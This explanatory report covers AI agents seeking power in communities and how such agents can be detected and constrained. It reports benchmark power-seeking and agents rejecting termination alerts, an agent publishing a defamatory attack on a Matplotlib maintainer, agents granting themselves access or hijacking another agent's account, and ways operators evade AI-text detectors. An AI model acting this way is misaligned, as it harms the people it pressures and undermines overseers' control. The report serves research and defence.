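In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested whether models seek power by putting seven of them in charge of a simulated Linux server and looking for actions that went beyond what each task needed. One task was to configure the remote login service. A model that also added its own key, so that it could get back in later, would count as seeking power.

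Each run consisted of ten tasks in a single conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. In one of the four conditions, the instructions warned the model that it would be terminated if fewer than 70% of its tests passed. In another, they told it that reviewers would look for shortcuts. A third condition included both statements, and the baseline included neither. Each model did ten runs in each condition, for a total of 2,800 tasks across all models.

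An AI judge flagged 51 tasks as power-seeking, and human reviewers rejected 11 of those flags. The remaining 40 are 1.4% of all tasks. The table shows the rates corrected for the judge's errors.

| Model | Corrected rate of power-seeking |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% |

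Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for more than half of the total, and much of what it did looks like confusion. It could see the names of upcoming tasks, and after finishing one task it sometimes started the next without waiting for instructions, guessing what to do from the name. Azarm and colleagues attribute many of these cases to hallucination. An agent can therefore exceed its authority by mistake, which none of the four explanations covers.

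The threat of termination did not make power-seeking more common. Before correction, the rate was 1% with the threat alone and 2% in the baseline, a difference of about seven tasks in 700. The threat did change how Claude Opus 4.6 behaved. When its pass rate fell below 70%, the model often went back to repair tasks it had failed earlier, and openly said it was doing so to avoid termination. Task difficulty seems to have mattered more than the threat. Models sought power in 8.7% of tasks that took them 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of tasks they finished within five turns, although Gemini's confusion on long tasks may explain part of this.

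To check that the test could detect power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, widen its role and resist termination. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, so it can detect blatant cases, but a model that seeks power without being told to would probably be less obvious. The human reviewers checked only a sample of the unflagged tasks. They found no missed cases and assumed there were none in the rest. The judge was also Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models under test.

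The low rates also depend on what counts as power-seeking. In some runs, the researchers sent a security alert with the correct code, telling the model to abandon its work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of the alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. The study's definition of power-seeking includes evading oversight and resisting termination, but the researchers recorded these refusals separately, as resistance to goal modification. This was arguably reasonable, because the alert arrived as an ordinary user message and Claude Opus 4.6 argued that an attacker could have copied the code. By contrast, the agents tested by Shapira and colleagues got into trouble because they believed almost anyone.

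A server task is also very different from life in a small institution. The server had no members to win over and no elections, and the models had administrative rights from the start. A run lasted at most 250 turns, whereas a candidate for Wikipedia administrator needs months of edits. SysAdmin is decent evidence that these seven models, all from 2025 or early 2026, rarely take extra access during routine technical work, but it contains almost no evidence about whether an agent would campaign for a role among people.

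### Elections and hierarchies among simulated agents

Simulated societies are more like institutions, because the agents have to deal with each other. But in most, the researchers decided in advance who would lead or what the agents would value.

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, published in April 2026, agents harvest a shared resource that regrows by a random amount each cycle and disappears if they take too much. Four of the agents are candidates for leader. Each writes a policy, the other agents vote, and the candidate with the most votes leads for one cycle. Groups with elected leaders did 55.4% better on a measure of social welfare and survived 128.6% longer than groups without them.

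The voters most often chose candidates who put the group's harvest first. This is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers wrote each candidate's character into its prompt, from altruistic to competitive, and decided which agents would stand for election. The leader also had an advantage over the others, since only it saw how much everyone had harvested, and it could lie about this in its report.

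*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) examines what agents do with power once they have it. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120. In each of up to 12 rounds they take money out, and whatever is left doubles, up to the original $120. The group can therefore take $60 a round, or $15 each, without shrinking the pool. In the first version, all four are equal and can take at most $30 each. In the second, a "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In the third, a "king" also chooses last but can take everything that remains. In the fourth, the king also tells the others the size of the pool and may lie.

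The table shows the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, for the six models with detailed results. Each case had only five runs, so 40% means two runs.

| Model | All equal | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
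| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With GPT-4o mini as king, the king took 96% of what the others had left, and the pool collapsed after one round. The payoffs encouraged this in the short term. An agent earned one point for each $3 it took, plus a quarter of a point for every dollar left in the pool. Taking another $3 therefore raised the taker's score for that round by 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 points and lowered the other three agents' combined score by 2.25. Over 12 rounds, taking so much was a bad strategy even for the king, because it destroyed the pool. In the runs that GPT-4o and o3 sustained to the end, the king took little until the last round and then took a large share.

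Borah assigned the roles in this game, so nobody had to seek power. The results are relevant to a community that has already appointed an agent. The same model that shared fairly among equals often ruined the group when there was no limit on what it could take, so an agent's good behaviour as an ordinary member may be a poor guide to how it will act in office.

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports deception and power-seeking in a community of 25 GPT-4o agents. The agents worked in factories, needed resources to stay alive, and could give each other gifts or attack each other. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or remove particular values. The population quickly collapsed when they removed benevolence from every agent, and outcomes worsened abruptly when only about a quarter of the agents lacked it. These agents turned on each other after the researchers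 had changed their values, so the experiment can't show how often unaltered agents would do so.

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of these problems. Groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents, drawn from up to five model families such as Gemma and Qwen, had to agree on a leader. In each round every agent voted and sent a message to two others, and the group succeeded if one candidate got at least 75% of the votes within 20 rounds. The agents had no assigned personalities or private goals, and gained nothing from winning or from supporting their own kind.

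When the agents could see which model family each of them belonged to, they split into factions along those lines. The researchers measured how closely the factions matched the labels, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The average was between 0.24 and 0.53 with true labels, depending on the group, and at most 0.08 without labels. When the researchers shuffled the labels, so that a Gemma model might be told it was Qwen, the factions mostly followed the false labels. Colour labels such as teal and coral had a similar effect.

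Labelled groups took about 1.4 times as many rounds to choose a leader and generated about 1.8 times as much text. In groups of 12 and 25, they were also about 15% less likely to succeed. The agents were therefore agreeing more with whoever carried the same label, not recognising related models by their writing style and conspiring with them. In a DAO where several AI delegates vote, a visible label such as the provider's name might be enough to produce a voting bloc that no operator planned and that was of no use to any agent.

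Del Giudice and colleagues also mention an incident outside the laboratory. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that roughly 700 of about 1,200 separately launched agents organised themselves on a shared message board, with roles and task assignments that nobody had designed. This is closer to unprompted authority than anything in the simulations, although a sensible team would also take on roles to divide up work.

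### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

The best-documented case of an agent putting pressure on a human office-holder began when an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun sent Matplotlib a small patch meant to make it slightly faster. The agent ran on the OpenClaw software and used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun. It submitted the patch on 9 or 10 February 2026 (sources differ), and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request on 11 February. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) notes that he was applying an existing ban on contributions from autonomous agents.

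The agent had also taken a "good first issue". Shambaugh wrote in one of his blog posts about the case that he had found the possible improvement himself and spent longer writing it up for newcomers than he would have spent making the change.

The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words on its website, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In it, the agent claimed that Shambaugh felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom", and used his record of contributions to call him a hypocrite. Shambaugh says the post also drew on personal information from elsewhere on the internet and presented invented details as fact. The agent then linked to the post in the Matplotlib discussion, writing "Judge the code, not the coder." In a second post, it listed what it had learned, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back".

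The agent later apologised but kept sending patches to other projects. The attack did not get the agent's code into Matplotlib. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth accepting from anyone. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link to the agent's post and had not read the full discussion.

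#### The personality file

OpenClaw agents have a file called SOUL.md that describes their character. The agent reads it at the start of each session and can edit it. Rathbun's operator later published the agent's version, which Shambaugh reproduced in full.

The file opens by telling the agent that it is important and not a chatbot, then adds, "Your a scientific programming God!" It tells the agent to have strong opinions, try to work things out before asking for help, keep answers short, be funny and swear when it suits. It also tells the agent "Don't stand down", not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you", and to champion free speech. The only firm rule is not to be obnoxious or leak private information, and "Everything else is fair game." The file ends with an invitation for the agent to update the file as it learns who it is.

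An agent that follows the file would be more likely to treat a refusal as something to fight, though the file contains no instructions to attack anyone and none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

#### What the operator said

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack and called the project a social experiment. The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and submit the fixes. The operator had told it to schedule its own work, run a blog and handle replies on GitHub. After that, the operator mostly sent it messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on one of its patches, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

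The operator denied ordering the post or reading it before it went online. After the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it only that "you should act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes an apology to Shambaugh that begins "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you". The operator did not explain why the agent had stayed online for those six days. Its account has since become inactive.

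#### Why the motive remains disputed

Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

Several things support the first possibility. According to Shambaugh's analysis of its GitHub activity, the account worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours into that stretch. The long posts followed each other too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand. They also read like AI writing, whereas the operator's own statement has spelling mistakes and a different voice. A person who wanted to cause trouble would probably not have stopped at one target and apologised.

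The operator may still have instructed the agent to do this. They could have sent it a message at any point in the 59 hours. Nobody outside has seen those messages, and because the operator is anonymous, their account of them can't be checked. They also had an interest in playing down their own part. Willison thought that an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but pointed out that it is also trivial to prompt one to do it. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* refers to an "alleged AI agent" and says that people were behind much of the supposed AI behaviour on Moltbook, the social network for agents.

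Rathbun's own testimony doesn't settle the matter either. In a later comment, it wrote that it had been advised not to waste effort arguing with maintainers, but that the advice came only after the attack, which agrees with the operator's version. But the same comment seems to claim that the agent deployed itself and gave itself the advice, so it is weak evidence.

If the operator told the truth, loose instructions explain much of the agent's behavior, since it was told to stand its ground, blog often and answer critics without asking, and it did all three. The attack may also have been a means to its task of getting patches accepted, since it demanded in the post that Matplotlib reconsider. Or the agent may have imitated the many angry posts that people write after a project turns them down, with no plan for what the post would achieve. There is very little evidence that it valued power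 for its own sake. It is not known to have asked for commit access or any other role, and it wanted to change one decision about one patch.

The personality file complicates even the explanation that the agent acted on loose instructions. Some lines contain mistakes that look human, while others read like a model's work. The operator could not say when "Don't stand down" or the line about free speech was added. If the agent added them, it was following instructions that no person had given it. An earlier copy of the file would help to answer this, as would running the agent again without those lines. But the operator had been switching between models from several companies, so a fair rerun would require knowing which of them wrote the post.

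## Detection: finding agents and noticing that they are gaining power

Members of a forum or software project usually can't read an agent's instructions or message logs, so they have to judge it by what its account does. They may want to know whether the account is an agent, and also whether any account, human or not, is gaining power over the others. A test for AI would not have protected xz-utils, because Jia Tan gained control of it before agents could have done the same.

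### Labels and writing style

Many coding agents label their own work. According to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), some commit code from a registered bot account, some add a line such as "Generated by Replit" to the description of a change, and some add the tool's name to the developer's name. The Replit line alone appears in 385,668 commits. Operators can usually remove these labels, so a missing label is only weak evidence that no agent was involved.

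A text detector estimates whether an AI wrote a passage. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial detectors available in June 2026, using passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 established writers and predated ChatGPT. Three leading models wrote the AI passages, either from a simple prompt or by imitating a writer's style after reading five samples of their work.

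| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text missed, simple prompt | AI text missed, imitated style | AI text missed, imitated scientific style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

An operator can therefore make detection less likely just by giving the agent a few samples to copy. Many community posts are also much shorter than 500 words. Chicago Booth's *Do AI Detectors Work Well Enough to Trust?* reports that the same three companies' tools lost accuracy on passages under 50 words.

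Detectors can fail almost completely on short social media posts. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) tested them on posts about disasters, some written by people and some by a small language model. Each detector's score was how often it rated a random AI post as more likely to be AI-written than a random human post, so guessing would score 50%. Fourteen set-ups scored between 40% and 52%. Retraining another detector on disaster posts raised its score to 82%, but much of the gain seems to have come from superficial differences such as punctuation and length, which an operator could change.

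Detectors can also be less accurate outside benchmarks. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used an open Pangram model with a threshold meant to flag 1% of human text. The model flagged 4.5% of English-only control pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones. Some of those pages may have contained AI text, so the true error rates could be lower. Still, a community whose members write in several languages should expect more false accusations.

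Software projects have more evidence to work with. In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) trained a program to tell AI-written pull requests from human ones after removing the agents' labels. It scored 0.89 on F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of AI work caught. A perfect score is 1. Using only the title and description, it scored 0.85, or 0.81 on projects it had not seen in training. Using only the code, it scored 0.65, so agents differ from people more in how they describe a change than in how they code it. Ghaleb notes that an operator could tell an agent to write plainly, like a human.

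The study also shows that reliable examples of human work are hard to find. Of 6,618 pull requests that its dataset labelled as human, 334 contained explicit signs of AI authorship.

Even a perfect text detector would show only that an AI wrote the words. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish a post, or runs a coding tool and checks the result, may submit much the same text as an agent working alone.

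### Timing and volume

An agent that runs on a schedule may leave a regular pattern of activity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used this pattern to investigate which agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, were running by themselves and which had a person prompting them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, which wakes them at set intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read and post. A person can also tell an agent to post at any moment, which breaks the pattern.

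The method uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Suppose two agents each post five times in 16 hours:

| | Gaps between posts, in hours | Average gap | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4, 4, 5, 3 | 4 | 0.18 |
| Agent B | 0.5, 1, 12, 2.5 | 4 | 1.17 |

Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign that an agent was running by itself and values above 1 as a sign of human prompting. Of the 7,807 agents with at least three posts, 26.5% fell in the low group, 36.8% in the high group and the rest in between. Li also traced the origins of six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness and a religion about crustaceans. None was traced to an agent in the low group. Three began with agents in the high group, one with an agent in between, and two with agents that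 had posted too little to classify.

This is useful evidence against those posts being spontaneous, but Li had no agents of known status to check the method against. Three posts also have only two gaps between them, which is very little to judge a rhythm by.

On an ordinary forum, regular posting would suggest a program, but irregular posting would fit a person, an agent that a person prompts, or an agent that responds to events. Li argues that people would find it hard to keep posting as regularly as a machine. An agent can imitate a person's irregular timing much more easily, because its operator only has to add random delays.

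An operator who wants a lot done quickly will find it harder to disguise the volume of activity. Four Moltbook accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in Li's data (131,399 of 405,707). Almost all of their comments with usable timestamps came on one day, 5 February 2026. On 877 posts where at least two of the four commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts, which is likely, although the study did not identify anyone.

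An agent trying to earn trust has no reason to behave like this. TomWikiAssist reportedly kept to a human editor's pace. A long stretch of activity with no break for sleep can still reveal an agent, as in the Matplotlib case, but an operator can schedule the agent to stop at night.

### Network addresses and links between accounts

A platform can see the network address each account connects from. Many accounts at one address may have one operator, and an address in a data centre suggests that a program is running the account. But thousands of real people can share one address on a university or mobile network. An agent on its operator's home computer connects from an ordinary household address, and operators can also rent residential proxies, as HermeneuticMind's apparently did on Wikipedia. Ordinary members can't see these addresses, so they have to rely on staff or a few trusted users,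 and in Event Horizon's case on the company that ran the agents.

Connections between accounts are often easier to see. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends looking for accounts that form unusually dense clusters or become active at the same time. This method works best against large networks. The accounts that pressured xz-utils' maintainer were few and wrote little, so a search for clusters might have found nothing.

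The number of accounts can also give a false idea of how many parties are involved. Li cites security researchers at Wiz, who found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have.

Published accuracy figures for bot detectors vary widely:

- Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, combined profiles, writing and sequences of actions, and reached 98.46% and 97.50% accuracy on two sets of AI-driven bots. One set came from a simulation. Part of the method turns an account's posts, reposts and replies into a string of letters and measures how far a computer can compress it, since repetitive behaviour compresses well.
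- *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) asked language models to spot bots and got 67% to 81% accuracy on three older benchmarks.
- Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, used only details such as an account's age and followers. The method rated a random bot as more suspicious than a random human 97.7% of the time, compared with 83.0% for a method that used text.

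Katyal's result suggests that history is harder to fake than writing. However, 46% of the human accounts in the test had Twitter's verification badge, which few ordinary users had at the time, and this made them easier to tell apart from bots. More generally, *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* warns that using randomly chosen human accounts makes detectors look better than they are, and recommends comparing bots with very active but harmless users.

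Reputation farming defeats detection based on account history. Katyal acknowledges that accounts that patiently build up normal-looking activity would get past the method, and Eostrix had two years of such activity.

### Asking the account

Some agents will admit to being an AI if asked. *RealityTest* (2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, gave 17 text models realistic roles, such as a bank's customer service agent, and asked them directly. Disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92% across models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, and GPT-4o's was 13%. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model, so it is worth asking in more than one way.

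Most people don't ask directly. The researchers described an ambiguous conversation to about 750 people and asked what they would say next. Only 31% of the replies were direct questions. Others asked about the speaker's life or requested a video call, and many did not probe.

The role an operator assigns also affects whether a model discloses that it is an AI. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), models asked about their expertise revealed that they were AI in 36.2% of answers when told to act as professionals such as neurosurgeons, compared with more than 99% when they had no such role. A direct instruction to hide the truth reduces disclosure further. In *RealityTest*, one such instruction brought disclosure below 30% in even the best models, and Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure By Design*, found that such instructions could suppress it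 almost entirely.

Gausen and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and California's BOT Act require disclosure but give little guidance on how it should work in conversation. An operator who wants an agent to pass as a human candidate for moderator will probably tell it to deny being an AI. A denial is therefore hardly evidence that an account is human, though an admission is strong evidence that it is an agent.

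### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector with low error rates can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags, because most accounts belong to people. Suppose a community has 10,000 accounts, 100 of which are agents, and a detector catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 5% of humans. It flags 90 agents and 495 of the 9,900 humans, so only about 15% of its flags are right.

In general, if a share p of accounts are agents, and the detector flags a share c of agents and a share f of humans, the proportion of flags that are right is

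cp / (cp + f(1 − p)).

The table keeps c at 90% and varies the other two.

| Accounts that are agents | Humans wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 90 | About 50 | 65% |
| 10% | 5% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9 | About 50 | 15% |

The 0.5% rate is a strict limit that Jabarian and Imas (2025) used to compare text detectors in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. Only Pangram met it without losing accuracy. Even at that rate, more than a third of the flags in the second row are false. High accuracy on a benchmark doesn't guarantee that most flags will be correct, because benchmarks often contain similar numbers of bots and humans. In the same community, a detector that correctly classifies 98% of agents and 98% of humans produces 98 correct flags and 198 false ones.

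Checking many posts from each account can raise the chance of wrongly flagging a human. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of human posts, and its errors are independent, a person with 50 posts has a 22% chance of at least one false flag. A community should therefore consider the overall pattern of results for an account rather than act on a single one.

Combining different signals helps more. Suppose a timing test catches 80% of agents and flags 5% of humans, and the community investigates only accounts that fail both this test and the original one. If the errors are unrelated, 72 agents and about 25 humans fail both, so 74% of the accounts investigated are agents. In practice the errors may overlap. For example, a person who writes in a second language might fail both tests by using an AI to translate posts and a program to schedule them.

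A community can also check only the people who are about to gain power. Among the 60 candidates in Wikipedia's first three administrator elections, a 5% error rate would have produced about three false flags. The proportion of correct flags would be no higher if agents were equally rare among candidates, but volunteers could investigate three people properly, which would be impossible with 495.

### Personhood credentials

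Another approach is to have people prove that they are people. A personhood credential is a digital proof that an account belongs to one real person, without saying which. It could work as follows:

1. A person goes to an issuer, such as a government office, and shows that they exist and have no credential yet. The issuer might check an identity document or scan an iris.
2. The person's phone creates a secret key. The issuer adds a matching public entry to its list of valid credentials, but never sees the secret.
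3. When the person joins a forum, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces the forum that the phone holds a secret matching some entry on the list, without revealing which entry.
4. The phone also combines the secret with the forum's name to make a tag. The same person always gets the same tag on that forum and a different one everywhere else.

The tag lets the forum reject a second account from the same person, but two forums cannot compare tags to tell that they share a member. It also makes it harder for a banned person to return under a new name. However, a corrupt issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist, and a person who gets credentials from several issuers could open several accounts.

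Credentials would make a Sybil attack much harder. An operator who wants 100 votes would need 100 people's credentials instead of 100 email addresses. But a credential proves only that a person holds it, not who writes the posts afterwards. Someone can verify an account and then give an agent the password, or sell access to the account. If people rented out their accounts for $20 each, 100 votes would cost $2,000.

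A forum could require a face scan at every login, but a person could do the scan and then let an agent use the account. Credentials are therefore more useful for protecting a vote than for checking a candidate, because an agent standing for office needs only one person willing to pass the checks for it.

### Measuring authority from public logs

A community can track power without knowing who or what is behind an account. Much of the information is already in its logs.

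| Measure | What to record | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Privileges held | Every power an account has, and when it got each one | Some permissions are visible only to administrators |
| Share of decisions | The account's share of merges, bans or payments | Routine decisions can outnumber important ones |
| Speed of promotion | Time from first contribution to each new power, compared with earlier members | A patient operator can wait |
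| Concentration of delegated votes | Each delegate's share of votes cast, and how many holders it comes from | One party may control several delegates |
| Accounts that vote alike | How often two accounts agree on contested votes | Members may simply share an opinion |

Jia Tan's rise shows why a community should keep a full list of the privileges each account holds. Each new responsibility looked ordinary for a helpful maintainer, but together they gave one account control of the code, the bug reports and the website. The promotion was not suspiciously fast, so its speed would have been a poor warning sign.

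An account can be very active without having authority. The four accounts that wrote 32.4% of Moltbook's comments could not ban anyone or decide anything for other members. One simple way to measure how concentrated decisions are is to square each person's share of them, add the squares and divide 1 by the total. Four maintainers who each make a quarter of the decisions score 1/(4 × 0.25²) = 4. If one of them makes 70% and the others 10% each, the score is 1/(0.7² + 3 × 0.1²), or about 1.9, which means decisions are slightly more concentrated than if two maintainers split them equally.

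A low score is normal in a small project, where one person often does nearly everything. A fall from 4 to 1.9 in a few months is more informative, especially if a new account caused it.

Delegated votes need a similar comparison over time. Event Horizon's pool was Arbitrum's 19th largest delegate, but nearly all its votes came from the DAO's own treasury, so its rank was not evidence of broad support. The records for such checks are usually good. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues, 2026) describes DAOs as making information about governance public while letting members use pseudonyms. Anyone can therefore see that an account is gaining votes, but not whether its operator also runs other accounts.

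Looking for accounts that vote alike can help detect agents, but the overall rate of agreement is a bad measure because most proposals may pass easily. If two unrelated accounts each vote in favour 94% of the time, they will agree on about 89% of proposals by chance (0.94² + 0.06²). Contested votes are more useful. Two accounts that vote at random on 20 evenly split proposals have about a one in a million chance of agreeing on all of them. But 1,000 accounts form 499,500 pairs, so there is still a fair chance that some pair will agree on all 20 by luck, and real members share interests that make this more likely.

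Votes that repeatedly arrive seconds apart would strengthen the case that one operator runs the agents, as the 12-second gaps did on Moltbook. Agreement alone is weaker evidence, because agents from separate operators may vote the same way just because they run on the same model.

### Watching for incidents on X

Public logs cover one institution at a time. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looked more widely for misbehaving AI, using posts on X. The study, written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, focused on scheming, which it defines as covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what developers or users intended. It also counted related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction.

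The researchers collected about 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A language model kept 183,420 that might describe an incident. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each one from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. After removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents with a score of at least 5. Nearly three-quarters of these scored exactly 5, which allows for partial evidence or doubts about credibility.

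The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the initial screening rose only 1.7-fold, so more discussion of the subject does not fully explain the increase. But OpenClaw and several more capable models came out during those months, and many more people may have been running agents. The researchers did not know how many agents were in use, so they could not tell whether each one had become more likely to misbehave.

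Relying on X also skews the sample. Its users include many technology professionals, so coding agents are probably over-represented. People working under confidentiality rules can't post what they see. Some screenshots may be fake, but the researchers believe the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than the number they found.

Their list of behaviours has no category for gaining a role or influence over a group. The closest is "power-seeking", which they define as trying to acquire excessive or prohibited resources. Their examples mostly involve technical access. A Gemini agent changed a settings file to give itself permission to edit a project's files, and another agent took over a second agent's Discord account after losing its own access. In the example closest to seeking a position, an agent allegedly recommended a design that kept it in charge of coordinating other systems,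 then admitted to a "control bias" when its user objected.

The attack on Matplotlib's maintainer was the highest-scoring incident, with 8 out of 9. The researchers classified it as "strategic misalignment" and judged that malicious prompting did not explain it. The evidence is disputed and does not justify that much confidence.

A search of this kind would also miss quieter cases, because it finds behaviour that alarmed somebody enough to post a screenshot. If an agent became a forum moderator by being helpful, with its operator's approval, it would have broken no instructions, and probably nobody would post a screenshot.

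## Safeguards: who may hold a role, what it can do and how it is taken back

Detectors miss some agents and wrongly flag some people, so a community can't base all its rules on knowing which accounts are AI. A ban on AI moderators works only against agents that admit what they are or give themselves away, but a spending limit works on any account that can make payments. Most of these safeguards are new for AI agents, and hardly anyone has measured their effect. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes et al., 2026) urges software projects to record review effort, rework and defects before and after they adopt new rules, so that researchers can compare the results.

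### Approving an agent before it starts

The English Wikipedia requires approval for each task that a bot performs. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, as it stood in May 2024, an application normally goes through these steps:

1. The operator describes exactly what the bot will do and links to discussions showing that editors want it done.
2. A member of the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of technically experienced volunteers, approves a short trial.
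3. The operator checks the trial edits and repairs any mistakes, while other editors comment.
4. The group approves or declines the task. A completely new task usually needs a new application.

Wikipedia's bot policy says that a bot's page must identify the operator's account, and that the operator must answer messages about the bot or make sure that somebody else does. An editor quoted in the policy compares approval to a driving licence, because driving without one is an offence however well you drive. TomWikiAssist had no approval, so Chaotic Enby could block the account without showing that its articles were bad. The agent admitted in a blog post quoted by Gizmodo, "I hadn't filed for approval".

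An approval system can't stop an operator who never applies. The Wikipedian points out that Wikipedia's bot rules developed to handle fast, high-volume bots, while an AI agent can edit as slowly as a person. One editor was willing to bet that anyone in the discussion could run an agent on the site undetected. An honest operator would also have trouble getting approval for general editing, because unsupervised bots are generally not allowed to make changes that depend on context, even spelling corrections.

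Wikipedia has stricter rules for bots with administrator powers. The operator must already be an administrator, and editors have to agree that they want the bot before anyone assesses its code. If the operator loses administrator powers for misconduct, the bot loses them too. A disclosed agent therefore can't gain powers that its operator hasn't already earned. Company laws that reserve directorships for natural persons have a similar effect and a similar weakness, since a human office-holder can do whatever an agent recommends.

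Libera.Chat, a chat network popular with open-source projects, requires bots to have permission from the people who run a channel. Its staff also assume that an AI agent may take any action its software allows, so telling an agent to stay in one channel is not enough if the software lets it join others. Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records that people kept connecting forbidden agents, and that several had emailed to say why they thought the policy didn't cover theirs. Staff chose not to name the forbidden programs in the policy because they expected operators of other programs to treat the list as complete.

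Libera.Chat also lets bots label themselves as bots. It describes a channel setting that keeps out labelled bots unless someone has invited them, and stops them from posting unless someone has given them permission. A bot's operator can avoid these restrictions by leaving the label off.

### Disclosure and sign-off in software projects

Outright bans on AI are less common in open source than the public arguments suggest. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classified 281 policies from popular projects and well-known organisations.

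| What the policy does | Share of policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code contributions | 83.3% |
| Forbids it | 14.9% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement | 67.3% |
| Requires disclosure | 48.8% |
| Makes the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |

They also found 188 countermeasures against poor AI submissions. About 91 were rules for closing pull requests aggressively, 39 were bans on users, and 26 were bans on fully autonomous agents. So many projects accept a person who uses an agent but refuse an agent working alone, even though the two may submit identical code.

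Projects have no common format for disclosing AI use. The Linux kernel uses a line in the commit that names the AI tool, while Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, forbids such lines and asks for disclosure in the pull request's description, so an agent that follows one project's rule may break another's. Contributors of poor work also seldom disclose their use of AI. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that contributors had flagged only 0.4% of the pull requests that the researchers labelled.

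The kernel also requires a "Signed-off-by" line, with which a contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code. According to a guide from Scientific Python, a community of projects that make research software, an AI must never add this line, because only a human can legally certify this. The guide recommends the same rule to scientific projects. All three of its sample policies also prohibit autonomous agents from opening pull requests.

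A sign-off gives a project someone to question when code turns out to be faulty. But it is only a line of text, and a script can add it, as can a person who hasn't read the code. Jia Tan, the maintainer who planted a backdoor in xz-utils, could have signed every change to the project.

Some projects relax their rules for people they know. *You can contribute if you* counts 17 projects, 8% of its sample, that distinguish new contributors from regular ones, and five that let trusted contributors use AI at their own discretion. This saves time, but it makes an established account more useful to anyone who wants to run an agent through it.

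### Vouching by known members

Vouch, a tool by Mitchell Hashimoto, lets a project's trusted members decide who may submit pull requests, instead of relying on a count of past contributions (Willison, 2026). The project keeps a text file of accounts these members have vouched for, and the software can automatically close pull requests from anyone else. Members can also denounce an account, which blocks it. At Ghostty, a terminal program Hashimoto created, a newcomer needs a maintainer to vouch for them once and can then submit pull requests freely.

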